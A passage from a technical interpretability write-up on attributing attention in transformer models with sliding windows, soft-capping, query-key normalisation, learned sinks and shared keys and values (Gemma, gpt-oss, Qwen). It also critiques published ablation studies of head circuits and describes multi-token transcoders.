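To apply a window, the model sets the score of every position outside it to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those positions a weight of exactly zero, as *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) explains for an earlier windowed design. A frozen-attention graph records these zeros like any other weights. The head's output is still linear in the residual stream, and the edges into a feature still add up to its pre-activation. The method therefore needs no change, although we know in advance where some of the zeros are.

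Suppose the answer to a question depends on a sentence 8,000 tokens before the end of the text. A global head can attend to that sentence directly. A local head with a 1,024-token window, which includes the current token, can reach back only 1,023 positions. Local heads alone would therefore have to relay the information, with one head copying it to an intermediate token and a head in a later layer copying it onward from there. Seven such hops cover only 7,161 tokens, so the relay needs at least eight.

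Each hop also needs its own layer, because heads in the same layer all read the stream before any of them writes to it. The first eight local layers in Gemma 3 are layers 0 to 4 and 6 to 8, so a chain of local heads can't deliver the information before layer 8. A global head in layer 5 could deliver it in one hop.

Counting hops also gives the distance beyond which information must pass through a global layer. The 40 local layers of Gemma 3 12B can together reach back 40,920 tokens. The 18 windowed layers of gpt-oss-120b, out of 36 in total, can reach back only 2,286 tokens, and those of the 24-layer gpt-oss-20b only 1,524. This limit is much less useful for Gemma 2, where two local hops already span 8,190 tokens, almost the longest text the model accepts.

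These are limits on what is possible, but long chains may be rare in practice. A chain's contribution is the product of its attention weights and OV factors. If every head in an eight-hop chain gave its source half its attention and copied the feature at full strength, 0.5⁸ or about 0.4 percent of the signal would arrive. MLPs could strengthen the signal on the way, but their features would then appear in the graph as nodes at the intermediate tokens.

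When Google DeepMind shortened Gemma 2 9B's sliding window from 4,096 to 1,024 tokens at inference, validation perplexity rose only from 1.63 to 1.64. This is some indirect evidence that removing the more distant tokens from the local layers does little harm on average text. But perplexity averages over many easy predictions, so it could barely change even if the model failed badly on the few that depend on a distant fact.

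### Fewer candidate heads, but hidden routes

The distance between an edge's source and target tokens limits which heads could have contributed to it. In the checkpointed graphs of Kamath and colleagues, each edge crosses one attention layer, and a head's loading is proportional to its attention weight. If the source and target are more than 1,023 tokens apart, every local head in Gemma 3 has a loading of zero. In Gemma 3 12B, which has 16 heads per layer, this leaves the 128 global heads as candidates, out of 768 heads. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 64 heads per layer, a distance of more than 127 tokens rules out half of the 2,304 heads.

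The window also limits how many positions compete for attention within a head, since the softmax in a local layer of Gemma 3 covers at most 1,024 positions, however long the text. Researchers have to check the mask before they read a table of feature pairs. The score they calculate for two tokens too far apart for the window may have large terms, but the mask sets the attention weight to zero, whatever the features.

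In the Aunt Sally prompt, earlier heads had to mark "Sally" as an aunt's name before later heads could attend to it. In a local-global model, local heads could do this marking, since "Aunt" and "Sally" are adjacent, and a global head could then attend to the name from thousands of tokens away. The global head's table would contain the feature for an aunt's name, but to complete the explanation, a researcher would have to trace that feature back through the local layers.

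Ordinary transcoder graphs leave out more detail, because one edge can cross many attention layers. If two local heads carry an edge between tokens 1,500 positions apart in two hops, the intermediate token must lie within 1,023 positions of both ends, which leaves 547 possibilities. With 16 heads in each layer, there are 547 × 16 × 16, or about 140,000, possible routes for a single pair of layers. The edge gives only the total over these routes, so the graph shows where the information started and ended but not which token relayed it. That total would also include any part of the edge carried by a global head.

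Dictionaries on the residual stream after every layer would expose the relay, because the information would have to appear at the intermediate token as a feature or as part of an error. Gemma Scope 2, the toolkit for Gemma 3, includes such dictionaries for all layers of five models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained these with 16,000 or 256,000 features, and trained million-feature dictionaries at only four depths per model. They set those depths at fixed fractions of the number of layers, so the widest dictionaries generally aren't on both sides of a global layer, where they would be most useful for tracing long-distance edges.

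The toolkit also includes transcoders with a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. The skip connection keeps the graph linear when attention is frozen, but it adds paths that pass through an MLP without activating any feature. Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues prefer, are available only for the 270M and 1B models.

### Most test prompts are shorter than the window

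The sliding window can affect a graph only if the prompt is longer than the window, and the prompts in the main public examples are far shorter. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds transcoder graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library uses frozen attention, and they acknowledge the gap this leaves.

They demonstrate it on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and strongly activated features for California, the model's most likely answer became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, but the prompt has about ten tokens and the window has 4,096. Their other case study, a Spanish sentence about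 Michael Jordan, is even shorter. For prompts this short, the sliding-window layers have the same attention mask as the global layers.

The same is true of the evaluation of Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues compared types of transcoder on graphs for the prompt "The National Data Authority (N" and found that cross-layer transcoders need fewer nodes than single-layer ones to account for a given share of influence. They measured how well their dictionaries reconstruct activations on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Given the window length in Google DeepMind's report, the last token of such a sequence can still attend to the first.

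Feature descriptions also come from short texts. Neuronpedia built its dashboard for one Gemma 3 12B feature from 512-token prompts, and its dashboard for one Gemma 2 2B attention feature from 128-token prompts. If a feature is mainly used to recall something from thousands of tokens earlier, its description might not mention this.

Memory use explains part of the preference for short prompts. Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active features grows linearly with input length, and that the matrix of edges becomes prohibitively large. Its size grows with the square of the number of features. In Gemma 3 12B, with transcoders that activate only ten features per layer and token (the sparsest setting in Gemma Scope 2), a ten-token prompt has 4,800 active features, and the full matrix takes up about 92 megabytes at four bytes per entry. At 1,025 tokens, the shortest length at which the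 sliding-window mask has any effect, there are 492,000 active features and the matrix takes up nearly a terabyte. The library lets users reduce this size by limiting the number of nodes they attribute from, but they must then choose in advance what to leave out.

Short prompts may also give a misleading picture of the local heads. Gemma's texts begin with a special start token, which every local head can use as an attention sink when the prompt is short. In a text longer than the window, tokens past the window can't attend to the start token, so a head with nothing to copy has to put its attention elsewhere. A head that looks idle on a ten-token prompt could therefore behave differently on a long document. This follows from the design, but measuring it would require long prompts.

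According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, earlier work found that a model's retrieval from its context depends on a small set of heads, and existing methods identify these heads by their attention patterns on literal copying tasks. If such a test placed the answer 8,000 tokens back in a model like Gemma 3, every local head would score zero at the answer's position. That score would be correct for direct retrieval, but the test would miss any local heads that relay the answer over the last part of that distance.

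### The heads that HeadVis lists first

Neuronpedia's attention data gives a first hint of how the roles of Gemma 3's layers differ. *Gemma-3-12B-IT*, the page for the instruction-tuned model, opens the HeadVis tool with eight heads from layers 5, 11, 17, 29 and 47, which are all global layers. *Gemma-3-12B*, the page for the base model, lists heads in the same five layers.

Users of the tool can select any of the 48 layers, not just the global ones. The eight heads are the top scorers on a metric, apparently the induction score, which is the first one offered. Only a sixth of the heads are in global layers, so the chance that eight randomly chosen heads would all be global is less than one in a million. For the larger model, Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* lists seven heads in global layers and one in layer 8, which is local, so local heads can evidently score high, though they rarely do.

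We can't tell from the lists which of two explanations is right. Gemma may have learned to do most of its induction, the copying of earlier sequences, in the global layers. Or the metric may favour those layers, because it averages attention over repeated tokens, and a local head gets zero for every repeat outside its window. The second explanation requires texts longer than 1,024 tokens. Lin and Chanin name the dataset used for the scores, pile-uncopyrighted, but don't give the text length in their announcement. Recalculating the score using only repeats within the window would distinguish between the two explanations.

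### Soft-capping in Gemma 2

The window leaves the score formula intact, but each of these model families also changes how scores become attention weights. Gemma 2 prevents extreme scores by passing each one through a function that levels off at 50:

s̃ᵢⱼ = 50 · tanh(sᵢⱼ / 50)

Capping doesn't change how a frozen-attention graph works, because the graph records the attention weights after this step. It does complicate QK attribution, because the capped score s̃ is no longer a sum of terms for pairs of features. For example, if two pairs contribute 30 each, the raw score is 60 and the capped score is 41.7. Each pair alone would have a capped score of 26.9, for a total of 53.7. Small scores barely change, so the "Sue" score of 5.3 in the earlier example would become 5.28.

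One remedy is to split the raw score as before and apply the cap afterwards. The cap is an increasing function, so it preserves the order of the scores, but it shrinks the gaps between them. For example, raw scores of 60 and 50 become 41.7 and 38.1, which reduces the gap from 10 to 3.6. The first position then gets about 37 times as much attention as the second, instead of about 22,000 times.

For a comparison of two positions, the sum can be rescued with a single constant:

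s̃ᵢⱼ − s̃ᵢₖ = c · (sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ)

Here c is 3.6 / 10, or 0.36. Subtracting one table from the other and multiplying every term by c gives contributions that add up exactly to the capped difference, and terms common to both positions still cancel. They would not cancel if each table were scaled separately to match its own capped score. The factors would then be 0.69 and 0.76, so a pair of features that contributes equally to both raw scores would seem to favour one position. The value of c applies only to these two scores and changes if a researcher removes a feature.

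Gemma 2 also caps its output logits at 30. This cap matters for a frozen-attention graph because the graph's edges add up to the logit before the cap, not after it.

### Query-key normalisation in Gemma 3

Gemma 3 replaces soft-capping with query-key normalisation, which divides each query and each key by a measure of its own size before taking the dot product. If rᵢ is the size of the query and rⱼ the size of the key, the score becomes

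sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / (rᵢ rⱼ)

Both sizes depend on all the features at their position, so the score is not bilinear. If we hold the two sizes at their recorded values, the score becomes bilinear again and the terms add up to its actual value. Attribution graphs already treat the residual stream's normalisation denominators this way. RoPE doesn't affect this, because rotating a vector doesn't change its size.

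However, freezing the sizes hides any effect a feature has on the score by changing the size of the key or query. Suppose a key and a query have a score of 6, and we add a feature at the key position whose key vector is as long as the existing key and perpendicular to both the key and the query. The key becomes longer by a factor of √2, so the score falls to 4.2. In the table, the new feature has a contribution of zero because it has no overlap with the query, yet removing it would bring the score back to 6. A researcher who tests an attribution by removing features therefore needs to recalculate the sizes, or the test will miss this effect too.

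All the positions being compared share the same query, so its size makes the head's attention distribution sharper or flatter without changing how the positions rank. The size of the key varies between positions and can change the ranking.

Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also normalise the output of each attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. This normalisation applies to the sum of the heads' outputs, so one head can reduce the effect of another by making the sum larger. Frozen-attention graphs and head loadings also need to hold the normalisation denominator constant.

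### A learned sink in gpt-oss

In gpt-oss, each head has one extra learned number in the denominator of its softmax. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Miller, who added a fixed constant there, and writes the learned version as an exponential. With b for the learned number, the attention weights are

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

The extra term acts like an additional position that has score b and contributes nothing to the head's output. The weights on real tokens therefore add up to less than one, which OpenAI explains lets a head attend to no token at all. This is especially useful in layers with a 128-token window, where the first token soon falls out of range and can no longer serve as a sink.

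A frozen-attention graph changes only in that the recorded weights have a smaller total. But what the graph leaves out may be easier to see with the sink. Suppose b is 2 and a head can attend to two tokens, with scores 1 and 0. They receive 24 and 9 percent of the attention, and the sink takes the other 67 percent. If a feature at the query position raises the first score from 1 to 4, that token's weight rises to 87 percent and the sink's share falls to 12. The feature has in effect switched the head on, but the graph does not attribute this change to it.

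QK attribution could explain the switch, and the learned sink makes one part of this simpler. In the "Sue" and "Lou" example, the researcher had to choose a rival token for the comparison. The sink provides a rival that is the same for every query:

ln(αᵢⱼ / αᵢ,sink) = sᵢⱼ − b

The table for a single pair of query and key tokens, minus the learned sink's constant score, accounts exactly for how much more the head attends to the key token than to the sink. In a model that uses its first token as a sink, the sink's score depends on features at the query position, so it would need its own table. Even with a learned sink, the researcher still has to compare two tokens' scores to explain why a head attends more to one than the other.

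Trying this on gpt-oss requires a dictionary of features. Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* lists sparse autoencoders that Andy Arditi trained on the model's residual stream, the kind of dictionary Kamath and colleagues used to split attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Building transcoder graphs would take more work. The ready-made transcoders that Hanna and colleagues list are for Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen3 models, and each MLP in gpt-oss is a mixture of 32 or 128 smaller networks, of which a router selects four per token. A graph would have to freeze the router's choices as well as the attention patterns, so it would not show the reasons for either.

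## Qwen and Gemma 4: keys and values shared between heads and layers

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B uses grouped-query attention (GQA). Each layer has 28 query heads but only 4 key heads and 4 value heads, so seven query heads share each pair of key and value heads. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 models add two more kinds of sharing. In the larger models, one projection supplies both the keys and the values of the global layers. In the two smallest models, many layers reuse keys and values from an earlier layer.

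An attention score can still be split into pairs of features when heads or layers share keys and values. But experiments are harder to interpret, because changing a shared key alters several scores at once.

### Every query head keeps its own score

If r query heads share each key head, query head h uses key head g = ⌊h/r⌋, counting from zero. Its score and its output are

sʰᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qʰ)ᵀ W_Kᵍ xⱼ

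output of head h at i = Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ W_Oʰ W_Vᵍ xⱼ

These formulas are the same as in the original design except for the label on the key and value matrices. The query matrices still differ, so each query head has its own fixed QK matrix and table of feature pairs, and QK attribution applies unchanged. A frozen-attention graph also applies unchanged, because the output is linear in the residual stream once the attention weights are held constant.

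A researcher can give each query head its own copy of the shared key and value weights and treat the model as having ordinary multi-head attention. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) does this for Qwen2-0.5B, which has 14 query heads and 2 key-value heads per layer. *TransMLA* (2025) uses the same copying to prove that multi-head latent attention can reproduce any GQA layer using a cache of the same size.

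The sharing does restrict the key side. A feature with decoder vector v at a key position affects the scores of every head in group g through the same short vector, W_Kᵍ v. If that vector is zero, the feature cannot affect the scores of any of the seven heads in a Qwen2.5-7B group. A researcher needs to compute the vector only once per group.

With GQA, Qwen2.5-7B has 4 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 28. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) claims that GQA "greatly simplifies" the analysis of attention heads because there are fewer keys and values to examine. This is true for the keys and values, but each layer still has 28 attention patterns, and each pattern needs its own explanation.

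### Editing a shared key

Suppose a shared key is the sum of two features, A = (2, 0) and B = (0, 1). Two heads read it, one with the query (1, 0) and the other with the query (1, 1).

| | Score of head 1 | Score of head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original key, (2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| A removed from the shared key | 0 | 1 |
| A removed only inside head 1's score | 0 | 3 |
| B removed from the shared key | 2 | 2 |

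Removing A from the shared key lowers both scores by 2. If the model's answer then changes, either head could be the cause. To find out whether head 1 depends on A, the researcher has to remove A from that head's score only, either by giving head 1 its own copy of the key and removing A there, or by subtracting A's contribution from the score directly.

The Aunt Sally experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku made this kind of restricted change, editing features only where the chosen heads read them. In Qwen2.5-7B, an edit to the key itself would affect all seven heads that share it, some of which the researcher may not have chosen. Query edits don't have this problem, because each head has its own query.

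The same asymmetry matters for pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero. Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *QK-Wanda*, calculate how much deleting one weight changes the attention scores. The squared change involves one head for a query weight, but for a key weight they sum it over every query head in the group. In the toy example, removing A gives a squared change of 2² = 4 if we count only head 1, and 8 if we count both heads. Their basic formula leaves out the causal mask and RoPE.

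The method was tested on 15 models, including several from the Qwen2.5 family. With half of the query and key weights deleted, its error in the attention scores was on average 60 percent lower than that of an older method that ignores how queries and keys interact. Yet at some settings Llama-3.1-70B predicted text considerably worse with the new method than with the older one, even though its scores were more accurate. The size of a change in the scores is therefore an unreliable guide to its effect on the model's behaviour, and so is the size of a term in a QK attribution table.

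### Pythia against Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that circuits, the sets of components that carry out a behaviour, are easier to find when several heads share one key and one value, as in GQA. Researchers generally expect circuits to spread over more components as models grow. Venkatesh claims that the attention design predicts this spread better than size does, and that GQA concentrates circuits in one or two heads.

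The study compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models. It covers three tasks:

- Indirect object identification: the model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a mango, and should name Mary as the recipient. The measure is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.
- Induction: a sequence of random tokens contains A followed by B and later ends in A, and the model should predict B.
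- Factual recall: the model completes facts such as the capital of France, from a set of 493 with one-token answers.

For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads by importance and greedily ablated them (switched them off one at a time, most important first) to find how many ablations destroy 80 percent of the performance. Venkatesh ran factual recall twice, once on the facts that each model knows and once on the facts that all three models in its family know.

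| Model | Query heads per key-value head | Indirect object | Induction | Own facts | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Pythia-160M can't do the induction task, so its entry there means little. Apart from that entry, the contrast looks large. A single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B changed the difference between the two names from 1.368 to −1.030, so the model ranked the wrong name higher. Ablating a randomly chosen head in a middle layer did no damage.

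A model with standard attention can evidently have a bottleneck too, which goes against the general pattern. On the 357 facts that Pythia-6.9B knows, four ablations are enough, and removing all the heads in layer 16 completely destroys its accuracy.

### One ablation can remove seven heads

The counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5 measure different things. According to Venkatesh's appendix, ablating one key-value head disables a whole group of query heads. One ablation removes a single head in Pythia but seems to remove six or seven in Qwen2.5.

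The lists of important heads support this reading. For indirect object identification, the top five heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0. Heads 6 to 11 share one key-value head, so all five belong to the same group. The top five in each of the other two Qwen models also fall into one group. We would expect this if the procedure switched off the shared value each time and gave the same score to every head that uses it.

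*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in a method that scores heads for their contribution to biased answers. The method uses each head's attention output, which gives 28 distinct scores per layer in Qwen2.5-7B. Using value vectors instead would give only 4.

Counting query heads removes much of the contrast. For indirect object identification, Qwen2.5's circuit has six or seven query heads and Pythia's has two to five, so Pythia's is smaller. For induction, the six ablations could have removed 6 to 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7 to 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, depending on how many fell into the same group. Pythia's 22 and 28 lie inside those ranges, so we can't tell from the counts which design has the more concentrated circuit. The difference is still clear only for the shared facts, with six or seven heads against at least 50.

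Venkatesh's count is still informative for disabling a behaviour, because one shared value is a single place to do it. But explaining the behaviour requires accounting for six or seven attention patterns, and the ablation doesn't show which of them matter. Zeroing a single head's slice of the output matrix W_O would separate them, because W_O is not shared.

### Damage at layer 0

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for both indirect object identification and factual recall is in layer 0. This is surprising because heads in layer 0 read only token embeddings, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence, such as who gave an object to whom. These heads may supply something that nearly every later computation needs, for example by joining the pieces of a word. If so, removing them would damage the whole model, and the low counts would reflect how easily the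 model breaks rather than where it recalls facts.

The controls don't exclude this. For indirect object identification the control was a middle-layer head, and for facts it was other layers. A better test would measure how much worse the model predicts ordinary text after the same ablation. The objection doesn't cover every result. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most important heads are in layer 23 for indirect objects and layer 4 for facts. In the larger Qwen models, the heads with the strongest induction attention are in middle and later layers.

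Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found a related problem with a different ranking, which scores heads by how varied each head's output is. In models of about one billion parameters, general-purpose heads in layers 0 and 1 ranked above the heads that the task depended on. Xu therefore selects heads by their attention pattern on the task, then compares ablating them with ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers.

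With this procedure, Xu found an induction circuit of three to six heads in Pythia 1B and a two-head circuit in OLMo 1B, whereas Venkatesh needed 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B. The comparison is weak evidence about the true size of the circuits, because Xu's two models had baseline scores of only about 4 percent and 1 percent on Xu's test. But it suggests that the count depends heavily on how the heads are selected and how the effect of ablating them is measured.

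Venkatesh also reports that Qwen2.5's circuits are more stable, because the top heads are the same for a model's own facts and for the shared facts, while Pythia's change. But Qwen2.5's shared set has 230 facts, or 70 to 86 percent of what each model knows, while Pythia's has 84, or 32 percent of what Pythia-1.4B knows and 24 percent of what Pythia-6.9B knows. Switching sets therefore changes the test much more for these two Pythia models. In Pythia-160M, where the overlap is 92 percent, the count is 135 both times.

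The paper is also inconsistent about some of its main results. Its table and one passage give one ablation for factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but another passage gives eight. Eight seems more plausible, because removing all the heads in layers 0 and 4 still left 12.7 percent accuracy. The model originally recalled 267 of 493 facts, or 54 percent, so if both figures refer to the whole set, accuracy fell by about 77 percent of its starting value. The "phase transition" that Venkatesh reports between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends partly on the number of ablations.

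The layer-0 test is also described inconsistently. The text attributes accuracy losses of 97.2 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8 percent in Qwen2.5-7B to a single key-value head, but the table lists them as the result of removing every attention head in the layer.

### The missing comparison

Even with consistent counts, the study couldn't isolate the effect of GQA. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe. The factual prompts differed too. Pythia's were sentences to complete, while Qwen2.5's used a question-and-answer format.

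Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, report the opposite contrast, in which GQA makes a single head less important by their measure. They ablated single heads at three depths in six models and counted how many of 30 correct answers changed. The most damaging head changed 43 to 63 percent of the answers in the models they classify as having standard attention, and 20 percent in those with GQA.

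But their classification is wrong for at least one model. They list Qwen2.5-1.5B under standard attention, but it has 12 query heads and 2 key-value heads, so it belongs with the GQA models. It also has the highest figure, 63 percent, so after the correction GQA models have both the highest and the lowest values. Usama and Chang caution that the figures reflect a head's general importance, not its role in producing correct answers.

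No published study appears to compare circuits in models trained the same way with and without GQA. Venkatesh says this comparison would be needed to isolate GQA's effect. A first step that would take less compute is to ablate Pythia's heads in groups of six or seven. If Pythia's counts then fell to Qwen2.5's level, ablation size would be enough to explain the difference.

Neither experimental design would explain why a head attends to a token. Ablation tests whether a model needs a component, and even that result depends on the ablation method. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a large drop in performance after setting a head's output to zero only as evidence that the model needs the head "under complete removal". Zeroing a value leaves the attention scores in that layer unchanged, so it tests the OV side. A circuit that is easy to locate this way could still have a QK side that is hard to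 explain.

### When the key is also the value

GQA still has separate matrices for keys and values, but global layers in Gemma 4 have "unified Keys and Values", according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) excludes the two smallest models, E2B and E4B, so keys and values are unified in the 12B, 26B-A4B and 31B models. In the 31B model, 10 of the 60 layers are global, and eight query heads share each key-value head in those layers.

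Bainsla (2026), in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, sets out the calculation. A global layer has no W_V. It computes one projection and derives both vectors from it:

yⱼ = W_K xⱼ

vⱼ = yⱼ / RMS(yⱼ)

kⱼ = R(j) (w ⊙ vⱼ)

RMS(yⱼ) is the root mean square of the projection's numbers, a measure of the projection's size. The learned vector w rescales each number separately. R(j) is the RoPE rotation, which acts on 128 of the 512 numbers and leaves the other 384 unchanged.

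A frozen-attention graph still works if it also holds RMS(yⱼ) constant. The head's OV circuit is then W_O W_K / RMS(yⱼ), which is linear in the residual stream. QK attribution also works if we hold the sizes of the queries and keys fixed, as in Gemma 3.

What changes is how the two circuits relate. In the original design, W_K and W_V can respond to entirely different features. A head can attend to "Sally" because of a feature for an aunt's name and copy only the name itself. In a Gemma 4 global layer, every feature that the head copies also enters its key. Over the 384 unrotated numbers, the score is

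Σ_d q_d w_d v_d

so this part of the score directly compares the query with the vector that the head would copy.

The head can still separate matching from copying. Its queries can be close to zero in the dimensions that hold content to copy, and W_O can give no weight to the dimensions used for matching. Comparing the directions that the queries use with those that W_O reads would give a first estimate of how far Gemma 4 does this, without requiring any trained features.

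Interventions become harder to interpret when the same vector serves as both key and value. Leaving aside rescaling, normalisation and rotation, suppose the vector (2, 1) from the toy example plays both roles. Head 1 has the query (1, 0), so the token scores 2. One other token, with the vector (2, −2), also scores 2. The head adds up the two numbers it copies from each token, so the first token supplies 3 and the second supplies 0.

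| Edit to the first token | Attention weight | Amount available to copy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
| A removed from the key only | 0.12 | 3 | 0.36 |
| A removed from the value only | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A removed from both | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

Removing A from the shared vector lowers the output by 1.38 (last row). This drop doesn't show whether A mattered because it attracted attention or because the head copied it. We also can't divide the drop neatly between the two roles, because the separate edits lower the output by 1.14 and 1.00, which add up to 2.14. To explain why the head attends, a researcher needs the second row, where only the key changes.

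Whether that edit is easy depends on the software. The serving programs that Bainsla checked store a full key and a full value, 1,024 numbers per token for each key-value head, so a researcher can change the stored key without changing the value. Bainsla's own format stores 640 numbers and uses the 384 unrotated positions as both key and value, which accounts for the 37.5 percent memory saving that Google DeepMind reports. Changing one of those shared numbers alters both the score and the copied content.

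Normalisation also makes B's contribution to the value depend on A. The vector (2, 1) has a root mean square of 1.58, so B contributes 1 / 1.58 = 0.63. Without A, the vector is (0, 1), its root mean square is 0.71, and B contributes 1.41, so removing A more than doubles the amount of B that the head can copy. In Gemma 3, normalising the keys could distort only the scores, but here the same kind of distortion also affects the content.

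### Keys from an earlier layer

The two smallest Gemma 4 models keep separate keys and values but share them between layers. Google DeepMind's technical report gives the proportions as 20/35 for E2B and 18/42 for E4B, and the denominators match the models' layer counts. According to *Gemma 4* (2026), the sharing layers come last in the model, and each reuses the keys and values of the last non-sharing layer of the same type, local or global. *kv sharing*, an explainer on Sebastian Raschka's website, notes that each layer still computes its own queries.

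Write xᵢ(ℓ) for the residual stream entering layer ℓ at position i. If layer ℓ takes its keys from an earlier layer m, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ(ℓ)ᵀ W_Q(ℓ)ᵀ W_K(m) xⱼ(m)

This is still bilinear, but the two streams come from different layers, so a QK attribution must use query features from layer ℓ and key features from layer m. Features read at the key position in layer ℓ may describe information that the head never received.

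In E2B, every fifth layer is global (4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29 and 34, counting from zero). Of the 20 sharing layers, 15 to 34, the 16 local ones must take their keys and values from layer 13, and the 4 global ones from layer 14. One dictionary at each of those two layers would therefore cover the key side of all 20.

An experiment that ignores this sharing could produce a false negative. Suppose a researcher removes a feature from the residual stream at a key token just before layer 20. Later tokens' attention scores for this token don't change in layer 20, because the model computed its key in layer 13. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the heads don't use the feature. Editing a key in layer 13 creates the opposite problem, because it changes the scores in that layer and in 16 later ones, for every query head in the group.

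Cross-layer sharing also simplifies the attribution graph. Once layer 14 has computed its keys and values, no head can read anything the model later writes at another position. A feature that an MLP writes in layer 14 or later therefore has no edges to other positions. A path through the top 20 layers can pass through at most one attention head, since a second head could not read what the first one wrote. If each layer had eight heads, there would be 1 + 20 × 8 = 161 routes through those layers, before counting token positions, compared with 9²⁰ (about 12 billion billion) without sharing.

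The same limit shortens the relays that local heads can form. E2B has 28 local layers with a window of 512 tokens, so each hop in a relay can reach back up to 511 tokens. Layer 13 and the 16 local layers that share its keys and values all read the same earlier version of the stream, so a relay can use only one of them. With the 11 local layers below layer 13, that allows 12 hops, or 12 × 511 = 6,132 tokens. If every local layer computed its own keys and values, a relay could make 28 hops and reach back 14,308 tokens.

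This also limits which explanations are possible. If the top layers of E2B picked multiple-choice answers as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, by attending to a "correct answer" feature, the model would have to mark the correct option by layer 14, because other tokens could not attend to a mark written later. There appear to be no published QK attributions for Gemma 4 that would test this prediction, but one could check it with a dictionary at layer 14.

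## Qwen3-1.7B: attention layers replaced by sparse heads

Every explanation of attention so far has used the model's own heads as units. OpenMOSS, an interpretability team at Fudan University, instead trains thousands of narrower heads to imitate each attention layer and builds the attribution graph from those. Its graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model with grouped-query attention, have nodes for both attention and MLP features. Each attention node has a list of the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention score.

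### Attention superposition

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer has more attention behaviours than heads, with each behaviour spread over several heads and each head contributing to several behaviours. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, compare this to MLP neurons that respond to unrelated concepts. They mention successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also copy words and complete acronyms. They also cite a study of GPT-2 in which attempts to interpret individual heads failed for more than 90 percent of them.

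Superposition would weaken a QK attribution, because no single head's table would explain a job that several heads share, and some large terms in a table might be unrelated to the edge under study.

Researchers have fairly direct evidence that one head can have several behaviours, as with the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but less direct evidence that one behaviour can be spread over several heads. Although they have built a toy model that fits five behaviours into two heads, for real models they mostly infer the spreading from dictionaries and replacements trained on attention layers.

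### Multi-token transcoders

An ordinary transcoder works on one token position at a time, so it can't imitate attention. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes that Anthropic published in 2025, describe a version that moves information between positions. A multi-token transcoder has three parts. An encoder computes the activation a_f(j) of each feature f at each key position j. The transcoder then moves these activations to later positions, using a mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that is specific to the feature. A decoder vector d_f finally writes the result to the residual stream:

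output at i = Σ_f d_f Σⱼ (Σₕ m_fh αʰᵢⱼ) a_f(j)

The number m_fh is the learned weight of head h in the mixture for feature f, and it can be negative. The mixture can also include a pattern that leaves each activation at its own position, which lets the transcoder imitate an MLP as well.

A mixture can isolate a behaviour that no single head shows clearly. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on "Sally" and 0.4 on a comma, while another puts all of its attention on the comma. Subtracting 0.4 times the second pattern from the first leaves 0.6 on "Sally" and nothing on the comma.

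Jermyn and colleagues trained these transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attended to surprising tokens, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s, or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction, and several often had nearly identical mixtures of heads. Many features attended to the current token and negatively to the one before it, and the researchers did not know why.

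To test for superposition, the researchers trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. A single head is a special case of a mixture of heads, so the restricted version was expected to do worse, and only the size of the gap is informative. The single-head features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often, which the restriction alone did not guarantee. The researchers call the result a moderate update towards attention superposition.

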